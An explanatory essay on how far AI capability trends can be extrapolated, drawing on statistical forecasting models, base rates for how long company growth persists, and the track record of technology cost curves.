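# How Long AI Capability Trends Last and How Much Weight Their Extrapolation Deserves

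## What a trend extrapolation claims and how it can fail

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster measures how fast a quantity has grown and assumes it will keep growing at the same rate. Economists have used this method to forecast national output, and engineers have used it to forecast the number of transistors on a chip. Many forecasts of artificial intelligence now rely on it too. They usually include a chart with a straight line drawn through steadily rising data points and extended past the last one, and the reader has to decide how far ahead to trust the line.

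An extrapolated forecast is sensitive to the doubling time it assumes. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits a doubling time of about seven months to data from 2019 to 2025, extends it to 2030, and projects AI roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. That increase requires a little over twelve doublings, or about 86 months at seven months each. If each doubling took ten months, the same 86 months would give a factor of about 390.

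Forecasters of AI extend trends in capability, training compute and algorithmic efficiency. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the policy research organisation RAND, describes all three and the two groups that track them most closely, Epoch AI and METR. Capability is what models can do, measured by test scores or by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and for the leading models it has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability.

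### Levels, growth rates and doubling times

Suppose a company builds parcel-sorting machines. Its best machine sorts 100 parcels an hour in year 0, then 200, 400, 800 and, in year 4, 1,600. On an ordinary chart, these levels curve upwards, and the latest jump is larger than all the earlier ones combined. A logarithmic scale gives equal height to equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 800 to 1,600, and the points fall on a straight line.

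The slope of that line is the growth rate, which is the change per year in the logarithm of the level. With base-2 logarithms, the growth rate is measured in doublings per year, and the machines improve by one doubling a year. The doubling time is one divided by the growth rate, so a level that grows by half a doubling a year takes two years to double.

Some measures are already on a roughly linear scale, so the forecaster adds a fixed amount each year without taking a logarithm. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a common capability scale, estimates a gain of 0.55 units a year. Three more years at that pace would add 1.65 units and bring the score to about 4.4 by October 2028. That score corresponds to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The paper calls the forecast naive because the trend could change if its drivers do.

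A straight line on such a chart is a claim only that the growth rate will stay the same. The claim can therefore be badly wrong even if the level rises every year.

### Four endings

Discussions of whether a trend will "run out" tend to mix up four different events.

The growth rate may drift back towards an average, which is called mean reversion. Its opposite is persistence, the degree to which past growth predicts later growth. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) found little persistence in the growth of national economies. Across countries, growth in one decade explained between 6 and 13 per cent of the variation in growth in the next. The paper then applied this pattern to China, whose output per head had grown by 9.7 per cent a year from 2000 to 2010. If that rate continued, total output would rise from $8.9 trillion in 2013 to $60 trillion in 2033.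 With ordinary mean reversion, growth would average about 3.9 per cent, less than half the earlier rate, and output would still more than double, to about $20 trillion.

A trend break is a lasting change in the growth rate, up or down. Pritchett and Summers cite Brazil in 1980 and Japan in 1991, which both went from rapid growth to long stagnation, and China and India, which sped up in the 1980s and again in the 1990s. Breaks can be hard to distinguish from mean reversion in the data. Rapid growth in developing countries often ends in a sudden drop, but averaging these drops across many countries makes them look like a gradual slide towards the mean. A forecaster who expects reversion should therefore not expect it to be gradual in a single case.

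Saturation is a flattening as the quantity nears a real limit. The standard shape is the S-curve, or sigmoid, whose growth rate equals its starting rate multiplied by (1 − level ÷ ceiling). This makes the ceiling hard to estimate from early data. If the sorting machines could never pass 51,200 parcels an hour, then at 1,600 their growth rate would have fallen by only 3 per cent, too little to notice in a noisy series. Real limits can also give way to new technology. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten essay of May 2026, describes how the airspeed record passed through several generations of engine, each of which improved until it met its own limit and a better one took over. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had sufficient reason to pay for the next generation.

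Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, apply the same idea to language models. They model capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for trained reasoning, and prove that a product of staggered S-curves can look exponential until the last one flattens. They also fitted a single S-curve to METR's time horizons, to which METR had fitted an exponential, and placed the bend in June 2025. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators*, models that OpenAI and Anthropic released on the day the paper appeared stayed on the exponential. This is strong evidence against the June 2025 date, but much weaker evidence against their more modest claim that the data alone cannot rule out either curve.

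Finally, scores may reach the test's maximum while ability keeps growing. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, rose from about 44 per cent in 2020 to over 86 per cent by 2024, compared with roughly 90 per cent for human experts. No model can score above 100 per cent, so the curve had to flatten even if the models kept improving. METR therefore chose a measure without a fixed maximum.

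The sorting machines show how easily an observer can confuse these endings. In the table below, each row starts from 1,600 parcels an hour in year 4. In the reverting row, the gap between the growth rate and an average of 0.2 doublings a year halves every year. In the break row, growth drops to half a doubling a year. The S-curve has a ceiling of 6,400 parcels an hour. In the last row, the test rig cannot feed a machine more than 3,000 parcels an hour.

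| What happens after year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The line continues | 3,200 | 6,400 | 12,800 | 51,200 |
| Growth reverts to an average | 2,430 | 3,200 | 3,940 | 5,480 |
| Growth breaks to a lower rate | 2,260 | 3,200 | 4,530 | 9,050 |
| The machines saturate | 2,560 | 3,660 | 4,650 | 5,850 |
| The test tops out (recorded figure) | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

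By year 6 something has clearly changed, but the four altered rows all lie between 3,000 and 3,700. By year 9 they differ widely, and one shows 3,000 parcels an hour for a machine that actually sorts 51,200.

### Fixed lines and random walks

Even if a trend never ends, some years will fall above or below its line, and a forecaster has to judge whether such a deviation will last. Suppose the year 4 machine had sorted 2,400 parcels an hour instead of the 1,600 that the line implied. If the excess is temporary, the series will return to its line, and the forecast for year 5 stays at 3,200. If the company has learned something that permanently improves its machines, growth continues at the same rate from 2,400, and the forecast rises to 4,800.

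Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write the two views as equations, with y for the logarithm of the quantity and μ for its growth rate:

- Fixed line: yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ
- Random walk with drift: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

In the fixed-line equation, e is the deviation from the line in a single year and does not carry over to the next. In the random walk, each year's level is the previous year's level plus an average step, the drift μ, and a random shock n. The shocks are permanent, so the level after t years includes the sum of all of them since the start. Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts on the costs of 53 technologies and found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

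The choice between a fixed line and a random walk matters most for the error band. If the yearly shocks are independent with variance σ², a fixed-line forecast h years ahead is off only by that year's shock, so its error variance is σ² for any h. In a random walk, the shocks from all h years add up, and the error variance is hσ². *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals of Deterministic Trend Models*, a teaching note, derives a 95% band of ±1.96σ for the fixed line and ±1.96σ√h for the random walk. If σ is 0.3 doublings for the sorting machines, the fixed-line forecast is good to within a factor of 1.5 at any distance, while the random-walk forecast is good to within a factor of 1.5 after one year, 2.3 after four and 3.4 after nine.

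These figures assume that the forecaster knows μ exactly, but it has to be estimated. An estimate of this drift from m past steps has an error variance of σ²/m, which adds h²σ²/m to the variance of a forecast h years ahead. When the forecast covers as many years as the data, this error adds as much variance as all the future shocks combined. Nau warns in *Notes on the random walk model* that the estimated drift depends heavily on how much history the forecaster includes.

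In *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series*, Stock and Watson (1988) use US output per head to give an example of forecasts that were "simple, intuitively appealing, and wrong." They drew one straight line through the 1950s and another through the 1960s, as forecasters in 1960 and 1970 might have done, and extended both to 1987. The two forecasts for 1987 were not close to each other or to the actual figure, and their error bands, which assumed a fixed line, did not give a reliable range.

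Both equations hold μ constant, so neither allows for a trend break, and the random-walk band is closer to a minimum than to a full account of the uncertainty. How much wider the band should be is an empirical question. Farmer and Lafond found several clear breaks among their technologies but judged that they were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

### The shrinkage weight

If past growth is only a partial guide to future growth, a forecaster needs to combine it with other evidence. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) proposed using the record of similar cases. They had noticed that people who predict an outcome attend to the details of the case and neglect how such cases usually turn out. Their remedy is to choose a reference class, a set of past cases of the same kind, and move the intuitive estimate towards the average of that class. The less predictable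 the outcome, the further the estimate moves. In their example, an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. The editor correctly picks which of two manuscripts will sell better 80 per cent of the time. Chance alone would give 50 per cent, so Kahneman and Tversky convert the editor's 80 per cent into a predictability of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

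The same correction works for a growth rate:

**forecast growth = w × recent growth + (1 − w) × reference average**

Here w is the shrinkage weight, which runs from 0 (ignoring the recent trend) to 1 (pure extrapolation). In the sorting machine example, recent growth is one doubling a year, the reference average is 0.2, and throughput in year 4 is 1,600 parcels an hour. The forecast for year 9 is 51,200 parcels an hour with a weight of 1, about 16,900 with 0.6, about 7,350 with 0.3 and 3,200 with 0. The forecast also depends on the reference class. With a weight of 0.3, raising the reference average from 0.2 to 0.5 doublings a year roughly doubles the forecast, to 15,200.

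Anyone who extends a trend chooses, knowingly or not, how much weight to give recent growth relative to the average. For national economies, Pritchett and Summers estimate this weight at about 0.3 for growth a decade ahead, and 0.44 for countries growing faster than average. They found that the International Monetary Fund's 2013 forecasts implied a weight of 0.48, while the historical record over similar periods supported about 0.26. The weight matters when growth is extreme, as it is in AI, but near the average rate every weight gives nearly the same forecast. Pritchett and Summers explain that this can make extrapolation look better than it is. Danish income per head grew at close to the average rate from 1890 to 1916, by 1.9 per cent a year, and they calculate that extending that rate over the next 94 years would have missed the 2010 figure by little more than 1 per cent.

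The formula is suited to growth rates that revert or break. It does not help when test scores are near their maximum, because measured growth is then close to zero regardless of how the underlying ability is changing. It also does not help near a real limit on the ability, where any constant growth rate will eventually overshoot. A forecaster has to check for both problems before choosing w.

One objection to shrinkage is that it almost never predicts the exceptional case. Kahneman and Tversky concede this, but reply that a forecaster who tries to catch the exceptions will wrongly label many ordinary cases exceptional. Much of the disagreement over AI trend lines is about whether AI is an exception, and people differ on who bears the burden of proof. Pritchett and Summers, drawing on national economies, where fast growth usually fades, place it on whoever expects unusual growth to last. Astral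 Codex Ten places it on whoever says the AI trend will stop short of some level, and points to official solar power forecasts that predicted a levelling-off year after year while installations kept growing. Both positions have historical support, but from different reference classes.

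## Base rates from finance: how long company growth lasts

Listed companies offer a much larger reference class than national economies, because thousands of firms publish comparable accounts every year. The price of a share depends on how fast investors expect profits to grow. Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, worked out how much growth the highest share prices implied. At the end of 1999, companies priced at around 100 times their forecast earnings or more made up about 12 per cent of the value of the US stock market. For such a company's multiple to fall to a more ordinary 20 over ten years while its shareholders earned 10 per cent a year, its profits would have to grow by 29 per cent a year. Historically, only about one in twenty surviving firms had grown that fast for a decade.

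Some economists had long doubted that past growth helped much in predicting future growth. Ian Little examined the 1950s profits of a small sample of British firms and called his 1962 paper *Higgledy Piggledy Growth*. Lintner and Glauber followed in 1967 with *Higgledy Piggledy Growth in America*. In 2000, Fama and French studied how well forecasters can predict profitability and earnings, but only one year ahead. Chan and colleagues extended the horizon to ten years and covered nearly every listed US firm.

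### The runs test

They selected firms at the end of each year from 1951 to 1997 and followed their growth up to 1998. The sample averaged about 2,900 firms. For each firm, they measured sales, operating income before depreciation, and net income (what remains for shareholders after all costs), excluding extraordinary items. They calculated all three per share, with dividends reinvested, to reflect the position of someone who holds one share.

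For the runs test, Chan and colleagues found the median growth rate each year and marked every firm as above or below it. A firm that stayed above the median for five years in a row had a five-year run. Half the firms are above the median each year, so if growth in one year had no bearing on growth in the next, 0.5⁵, or 3.1 per cent, would have a five-year run. A higher share is a sign of persistence. Because the test uses only a firm's position relative to the median, one year of extreme growth cannot dominate the result.

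| Share of surviving firms above the median every year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| Sales, all firms | 16.9% | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| Operating income, all firms | 13.0% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Net income, all firms | 12.2% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Sales, technology firms | 19.1% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Operating income, technology firms | 14.9% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
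| Net income, technology firms | 13.5% | 4.1% | 0.4% |

On average, 118 of 1,878 surviving firms beat the median in sales growth every year for five years, twice the 59 expected by chance. In net income growth, 57 firms did, about as many as chance would produce. Over ten years, 11 of 1,265 firms beat the median every year in sales growth and only two did in net income growth, where chance would produce about one. The technology group, which includes pharmaceutical companies, did a little better in net income growth over five years, with 14 of 331 firms beating the median every year when chance would produce ten.

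Chan and colleagues also ran the test only on firms with a record of above-median growth, which addresses the objection that most firms are mediocre. Of the firms that had beaten the median in sales growth for three years, 22.8 per cent did so for another three, nearly double the 12.5 per cent expected by chance. Longer records were more informative. After a three-year run in sales growth, 59 per cent of firms beat the median in the following year, compared with 63 per cent after a five-year run. For net income growth, a three-year record had no predictive value, as 12.5 per cent of those firms beat the median for another three years, exactly the rate expected by chance.

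Allowing for a few bad years also revealed little persistence in growth. Chance alone would put 4.4 per cent of firms above the median in exactly eight years out of ten, and 4.8 per cent achieved this in net income growth. Some allowance is reasonable, since even Microsoft narrowly missed a ten-year run because of its 1994 result.

### Why sales growth persists and earnings growth does not

A shift in what customers want tends to last for years, and a firm can keep its sales rising by opening stores or entering new markets. It can also raise sales by cutting prices, offering easier credit or pursuing market share regardless of the expense, but these methods reduce its profit margin. Chan and colleagues point to the internet companies of the late 1990s, whose sales grew rapidly while their losses mounted.

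Competition works on profits more directly. Rivals enter unusually profitable lines of business and drive margins down, while some firms leave unprofitable ones, allowing those that remain to recover. This process affects the growth of profits but need not eliminate differences in their level. Ivey Business School's *Boring Is Beautiful* (2026), an account of a talk by Brian Chingono of the fund manager Verdad, distinguishes the quality of a company's profitability, which persists, from growth in its earnings, which does not. A firm can keep earning high margins for years while its profits grow no faster than average.

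Profit is also a small difference between two large numbers. A firm with sales of 100 and costs of 95 makes a profit of 5. If sales rise by 10 per cent and costs by 8 per cent, profit rises by 48 per cent, to 7.4. If sales rise by the same 10 per cent but costs rise by 12 per cent, profit falls by 28 per cent, to 3.6.

Such noise blurs the trend and also pushes reported growth in opposite directions in consecutive years. Suppose a firm's profits would have been 100, 110, 121 and 133, but a lawsuit costs it 30 in the second year. It reports 100, 80, 121 and 133, so its growth rates are −20, +51 and +10 per cent. The underlying business grew steadily, yet the firm fails the runs test in the first growth period and appears to grow exceptionally fast in the next. A finding that growth in reported earnings does not persist therefore partly reflects noise in the accounts, and underlying growth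 may persist somewhat more than the test suggests.

### Growth relative to other firms

The runs test compares firms with one another. Even if every company at least doubled its profits every year, but at different rates, half would still fall below the median growth rate, and the test could find no persistence. A firm whose growth slowed from 40 to 12 per cent a year might keep its run going, if 12 per cent was still above the median.

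Median growth was steady, with net income per share rising by a little under 10 per cent a year over ten-year periods. After subtracting dividends and inflation, Chan and colleagues put real growth at about 3.5 per cent, close to the 3.4 per cent average for the US economy from 1950 to 1998. Fast-growing companies thus fell back towards the growth rate of the economy, not towards zero. These results give a base rate for how long companies outgrow their peers, not for how long a whole industry or a technology such as AI keeps growing.

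### Firms that disappear and firms that lose money

Only firms that stay listed can complete a run, and fewer than half of the 2,900 firms in an average year were still listed ten years later. Chan and colleagues compared firms that lasted the full ten years with firms that lasted at least five but then dropped out. Five-year runs in net income occurred in 3.4 per cent of the surviving firms and 2.3 per cent of those that dropped out. Among technology firms, the figures were 5.2 and 3.2 per cent. Survivorship therefore makes growth look more persistent than it was. This strengthens the result for earnings and slightly weakens the one for sales.

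Losses cause a different problem, because a percentage growth rate from a negative base has no meaning. In an average year, 29 per cent of firms had negative net income. For the runs test, Chan and colleagues ranked all firms by the change in their income relative to the share price, and gave each loss-making firm the growth rate at the same rank among profitable firms. They left loss-making firms out of their tables of long-run growth rates. Very small profits are also a problem, because they can inflate growth rates. Earnings that rise from one cent a share to five have grown by 400 per cent, and one-year growth in net income at the 98th percentile averaged 435 per cent. Sales are never negative and seldom close to zero, which is another reason to trust the sales figures more.

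### Newer data and large technology firms

The original sample ends before the rise of today's largest technology companies. Sloan and Wang (2023), in *Predictable EPS growth and the performance of value investing*, repeated the runs test on US firms from 1998 to 2020. They also applied it to recurring earnings, a cleaner measure that leaves out one-off items such as asset write-downs. The table gives the share of firms with five-year runs in each period. Chance would again produce 3.1 per cent.

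| Five-year runs | All firms | Technology firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, 1951–1998 (Chan and colleagues) | 6.3% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| Sales, 1998–2020 (Sloan and Wang) | 10.3% | 11.9% | 18.9% |
| Net income, 1951–1998 (Chan and colleagues) | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Net income, 1998–2020 (Sloan and Wang) | 2.8% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| Recurring earnings, 1998–2020 (Sloan and Wang) | 3.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% |

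Sales growth became more persistent, most of all among large firms, while the persistence of net income growth stayed at the level expected by chance. Removing one-off items raised the figure for earnings from 2.8 to 3.8 per cent, as would be expected if noise had obscured some persistence.

The 3.1 per cent benchmark is too low for large firms, however, because they beat the median more than half the time. In sales, 63.7 per cent of them did so in the first year. If their chance were the same every year and independent of earlier years, 10.5 per cent would beat the median five years running, well below the actual 18.9 per cent. In recurring earnings, the first-year figure was 53.0 per cent, which gives 4.2 per cent over five years, only slightly below the actual 4.8 per cent. Large companies in this period were good at sustaining sales growth, but there is little evidence that they could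 sustain earnings growth.

Per-share figures can also overstate a mature technology company's growth. Sloan and Wang give the example of Apple, whose net income grew by about 14 per cent a year from 2016 to 2020, while its earnings per share grew by 20 per cent because it bought back about 4 per cent of its shares each year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, grew by about 16 per cent on both measures.

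A second replication found less persistence in sales. The Ben Graham Centre for Value Investing's *Persistence and Predictability of Growth* (2026), a set of slides with research by Verdad, covers US firms from 1997 to 2022 and puts five-year runs at 5.9 per cent for revenue and 4.7 per cent for pre-tax earnings. In Europe and Japan, the figures were 4.5 and 3.8 per cent. Verdad used a different database from Sloan and Wang, and the gap between its 5.9 per cent and their 10.3 per cent, for nearly the same country and years, is a reason not to read much into the exact number. Both replications found more persistence in sales than in earnings. Verdad also found that US firms in the top quarter for growth in pre-tax earnings beat the median in the following year only 45 per cent of the time.

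### From runs to a shrinkage weight

A run is an awkward unit for a forecaster, who needs to know how much of a firm's unusual growth to carry forward. The two-year figures allow a rough conversion. If growth rates in successive years follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, the share of firms above the median in both years is

**¼ + arcsin(ρ) ÷ 2π**

Chan and colleagues found that 28.8 per cent of firms had above-median sales growth two years running, which implies a correlation of about 0.24 between one year's growth and the next. The correlation is 0.04 for operating income and −0.01 for net income. The same conversion of Sloan and Wang's results gives 0.38 for sales, 0.07 for recurring earnings and −0.04 for net income. These figures are approximations, because the conversion assumes a bell curve and real growth rates have far more extreme values. If growth rates are equally spread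 out in both years, the correlation is also the shrinkage weight for a forecast one year ahead. The weight for sales is then near the 0.3 that Pritchett and Summers estimated for national economies a decade ahead, and the weight for earnings is close to zero.

Past growth is a weaker guide to later growth over longer periods. Chan and colleagues tried to predict five-year growth from nine variables, including past sales growth, share valuations, research spending and analysts' forecasts. Together, the variables explained about 12 per cent of the variation between firms in sales growth and 3 per cent in net income growth. With the other eight variables held fixed, an extra percentage point of past sales growth was associated with only 0.025 points of later sales growth, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Some of the other variables contain the same information as past growth, so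 the weight past growth deserves is probably higher than 0.025, but these results don't support a large one.

Sloan and Wang dispute how unpredictable earnings are. Their model explains about 25 per cent of the variation in five-year growth of recurring earnings, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between prediction and outcome. This improves on 3 per cent but doesn't support extending trends, because the model relies heavily on current share prices and on analysts' forecasts for particular years, and past sales growth still adds almost nothing to it. Part of the growth it predicts is also recovery, as many of the fastest growers had been doing badly. The tenth of firms whose earnings grew fastest had started with a median return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' capital) of 4.4 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent for the tenth that did worst.

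### Analysts' forecasts against outcomes

Professional analysts know far more about a company than its growth rate, so their record shows what informed judgement can add. Chan and colleagues used analysts' forecasts from 1982 to 1998 to sort firms into five groups by expected long-term earnings growth. In the top group, the median forecast was 22.4 per cent a year, but the median firm achieved 9.5 per cent a year over five years. The corresponding figures for the bottom group were 6.0 and 2.0 per cent.

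The forecasts were too high on average and too spread out. Analysts expected a gap of 16.4 points between the top and bottom groups, but the actual gap was 7.5. The ratio of the actual gap to the predicted one, 0.46, is roughly the shrinkage weight that a user of the forecasts should have applied. The other rows of the table show the same calculation for the two later studies, which measured growth over three years.

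| Forecast and outcome, % a year | Top group: forecast | Top group: outcome | Bottom group: forecast | Bottom group: outcome | Share of gap realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues: net income, long-term forecasts | 22.4 | 9.5 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.46 |
| Sloan and Wang: recurring earnings, long-term forecasts | 26.0 | 16.0 | 5.8 | 8.1 | 0.39 |
| Sloan and Wang: recurring earnings, year-by-year forecasts | 40.1 | 28.6 | −0.3 | 2.2 | 0.65 |
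| Ben Graham Centre for Value Investing: revenue | 19.4 | 15.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.86 |
| Ben Graham Centre for Value Investing: pre-tax earnings | 50.7 | 21.6 | 2.5 | −3.7 | 0.52 |

Even 0.46 is too high, because the median leaves out the roughly 38 per cent of firms in Chan and colleagues' top group that disappeared between the first and fifth years. When the researchers instead tracked each group as a portfolio, including firms that lost money or later vanished, the gap in growth shrank to 3.3 points, a fifth of what analysts had predicted. A firm's dividend yield, which anyone could look up in a newspaper, predicted long-term growth about as well as the analysts did.

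Sloan and Wang show that some of this failure came from the choice of forecast. Analysts' long-term figure seems to describe growth of the whole firm, while investors need growth per share. When Sloan and Wang calculated growth from analysts' separate earnings forecasts for each of the next few years, the fraction of the gap realised rose from 0.39 to 0.65, although the top group still fell well short of expectations.

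Verdad's figures show the same contrast between sales and earnings, with analysts predicting revenue much better than profit. Verdad invests in cheap, unfashionable companies, so it benefits if clients believe that growth disappoints. Lakonishok has a similar interest because he co-founded the value-investing firm LSV Asset Management. But Sloan and Wang, who dispute much of the 2003 paper, also found that analysts were too optimistic about the fastest-growing companies.

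Chan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the optimism. Analysts may give too much attention to evidence that confirms a favourable view, and upbeat forecasts help their employers earn trading commissions and investment banking fees. In mid-2001, analysts expected long-term growth of about 18 per cent a year for US companies and 11 per cent for companies of similar size elsewhere, where research and banking were less closely tied.

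### Whether investors extrapolate, and the firms that kept growing

Chan and colleagues argue that analysts' optimism misleads investors, or at least that investors make the same mistake. They looked at firms with five-year runs in net income and compared share prices with book value, the accounting value of shareholders' capital. At the start of the run, the median firm had 69 cents of book value for every dollar of market price, a typical ratio. By the end it had 37 cents. Investors had not foreseen the growth, and after it happened they paid high prices for shares in firms that were no more likely than others to repeat it.

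Sloan and Wang offer a different explanation. Firms that have just grown quickly also earn high returns on their capital, which justify a high price relative to book value even if nobody expects further growth. Once they controlled for this, the sign of extrapolation disappeared. Prices relative to earnings also support their explanation. After five years, the fastest growers had lower prices relative to earnings than the slowest, as if investors expected the fast growers' profits to level off. Iachan and Riva (2024), in *Subjective beliefs, disagreement, and market return predictability*, studied the market as a whole. If investors regularly put too much faith in growth forecasts, high forecasts should precede poor returns, but in data from 1981 to 2022 they found only limited evidence that forecasts predict returns at all. The evidence that analysts' long-term forecasts are too extreme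 is therefore solid, but whether market prices extrapolate too far remains an open question.

Some companies did sustain high growth. A tenth of the surviving firms in Chan and colleagues' sample increased their sales per share by at least 18 per cent a year for ten years. *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, 2016) covers the world's 1,000 largest companies by market value since 1950. According to a summary by TheFinance.sg, 18.1 per cent of those that started with sales below $325 million, in 2015 dollars, grew by more than 20 per cent a year for a decade. That rate is high, but a company with such small sales has to be unusually promising to rank among the most valuable. In Sloan and Wang's sample, 6.3 per cent of large firms beat the median in sales growth ten years in a row, about six times the share expected by luck given their first-year success rate.

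The two camps disagree about whether anyone could have picked these firms beforehand. For sales, a long record of growth was a useful clue. For earnings, Chan and colleagues compare the odds of spotting the next Microsoft to those of winning the lottery. The best clue they found was spending on research and development. Net income grew about 2.5 percentage points a year faster over the next five years at firms that spent 10 per cent of their sales on it than at firms that spent nothing. That advantage disappears in Sloan and Wang's fuller model of the years after 1998.

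## Base rates from technology forecasting: how reliable performance curves are

Some technologies have improved quickly for decades, while others have hardly improved at all. Companies, by contrast, tend to fall back towards their peers after growing unusually fast. Farmer and Lafond compare solar power with coal. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. The price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Researchers call records like these performance curves, and have tested on dozens of them whether extending the line would have given correct forecasts.

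### Two rules for falling costs

Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, Moore's law holds that the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year:

**cost in year t = starting cost × e^(μt)**

Here μ is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost, and it is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper.

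In a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, Theodore Wright related cost to experience instead of time. Under Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimate in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that solar modules become about 23 per cent cheaper with each doubling.

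Taken literally, Moore's law and Wright's law imply different causes. Under Moore's law, costs fall over time whatever anybody does. Economists often read Wright's law as learning by doing, which would mean a government could make a technology cheaper by buying more of it. In practice the two laws are hard to tell apart. Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if cumulative production grows at a constant rate, each law implies the other. For example, the log of solar's cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year, and the log of its cost changed by −0.380 for each unit of that growth. Multiplying the two gives −0.121 a year, the same figure Lafond and colleagues obtained from the cost series alone.

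Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes. If solar production had begun to grow half as fast, Wright's law would have predicted a fall of 0.06 a year, while Moore's law would still have predicted 0.12. A forecaster who uses Wright's law to predict the cost on a particular date must therefore also forecast production. For example, *From Sputnik to Starship* projects that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. This projection assumes that the payload launched each year keeps growing by 13.3 per cent, its average since 2010.

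### Six rules, 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran the first large comparison of such rules. They gathered cost and production records for 62 technologies, each covering 10 to 39 years, and tested six formulas by hindcasting (backtesting). They picked a past date, fitted each formula to the data before it, forecast the later costs and measured the error.

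Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule based only on annual production, which attributes progress to economies of scale, did worse over short horizons. A formula that combined time with cumulative production had enough free parameters to fit the noise in past data. It matched that data well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

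Sahal's explanation accounts for the near tie, since production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

All the rules made large errors even one year ahead, partly because Nagy and colleagues fitted fixed lines. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift, which starts each forecast from the latest cost.

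### Forecasting from every past date

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The rates of decline varied widely.

| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly fall in cost | Yearly shock (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 0.83 |
| Hard disk drives | 20 | 44% | 0.32 |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 0.24 |
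| Solar modules | 34 | 10% | 0.15 |
| Polystyrene | 26 | 6% | 0.09 |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 20 | 4% | 0.05 |

K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the logarithm of cost. A K of 0.15 means that in a typical year the cost ends up about 15 per cent above or below the trend. Technologies that improved faster also had a higher K, which rose by about 0.76 for each extra unit of yearly improvement. Fast progress was therefore not much steadier, relative to its speed, than slow progress.

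For each technology and each possible starting year, Farmer and Lafond took the six annual costs up to that year, which give five yearly changes. They averaged these changes to estimate the drift and extended it from the last cost for up to 20 years, producing 6,391 forecasts in all. Because a 30 per cent error is ordinary for hard drives but very unusual for wind turbines, they divided each error by the K estimated from the same six years. They could then pool the errors from all 53 technologies and test whether they grew with the forecast horizon as the random walk predicts.

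### Where the error comes from

As with the sorting machines, a random-walk forecast can miss because of future shocks or because of a misjudged drift. Write μ for the true drift and μ̂ for the forecaster's estimate, the average of the last m yearly changes. A forecast τ years ahead then misses by

**error = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of τ future shocks**

If the shocks are independent, each with variance K², their sum has variance τK². The estimate μ̂ has variance K²/m, which the forecast multiplies by τ². Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so the two variances add up:

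**error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)**

More historical data doesn't reduce the τ term, which comes from future random shocks. The τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the drift. It shrinks with more data but grows with the square of the forecast horizon, so it dominates distant forecasts.

If a forecaster has 20 yearly changes and looks 10 years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is K²(10 + 100/20), or 15K², and a third of it comes from error in the estimated slope. With only six yearly changes and a two-year horizon, the variance is K²(2 + 4/6), or about 2.7K², and the slope contributes a quarter. The typical errors are the square roots, about 3.9K and 1.6K. The short record adds less error than one might expect because the forecast looks only two years ahead.

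### Shocks that carry over

The pooled errors grew with the horizon in the way the formula predicts, but they were too large throughout. Squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond traced the excess to shocks that spill over from one year into the next. In their revised model, the change in a given year is the drift plus a new shock plus a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. An expensive year then tends to precede another, and the errors cancel out less. The variance becomes

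**K² ÷ (1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]**

For long records and distant horizons, this is close to the simple formula multiplied by (1 + θ)² ÷ (1 + θ²).

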